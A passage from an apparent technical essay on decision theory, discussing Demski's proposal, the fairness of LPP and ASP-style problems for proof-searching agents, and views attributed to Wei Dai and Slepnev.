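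Demski's proposal gives the agent time to practise on smaller cases and a program, much like U, that returns its final utility. An agent that practised on LPPs with small time limits could notice that it loses by deciding late. Demski acknowledged that an agent might notice this too late, and that two-boxing would then probably be the best it could do.

Under the regret-free rule, a problem can count as unfair to an agent only because the agent is slow at reading a long number, which is a weakness a test ought to reveal. Suppose N has a million binary digits, and a proof-searching agent wrongly believes that it faces the earlier two-line program, which scores an odd answer 1 and an even answer 0. The proofs about that program are short, so a simple search could find them long before step N, and the agent would return 1 and get the million. The agent does better by optimising for the wrong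 world, so the LPP counts as unfair to it, even though the false belief helps only because the agent reads N so slowly.

Wei Dai saw little use in defining a fair class that excludes ASP. He would rather look for the decision theory that gets the best results on the problems agents will actually face. He argued that if one theory handles ASP-like problems and another handles the rest, an agent could identify the kind of problem and then apply the right theory. The combination of a text pattern and an exhaustive search described earlier works this way in the LPP, as long as identifying the problem takes fewer than N steps.

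The diagonal construction can't excuse the failure either, because it requires a world built around a particular agent, and a random N is chosen without regard to any agent. The pattern-matching agent wins the basic and swapped LPPs without knowing N in advance. Slepnev wanted an agent that could do this by general reasoning, and by that standard the failure counts.
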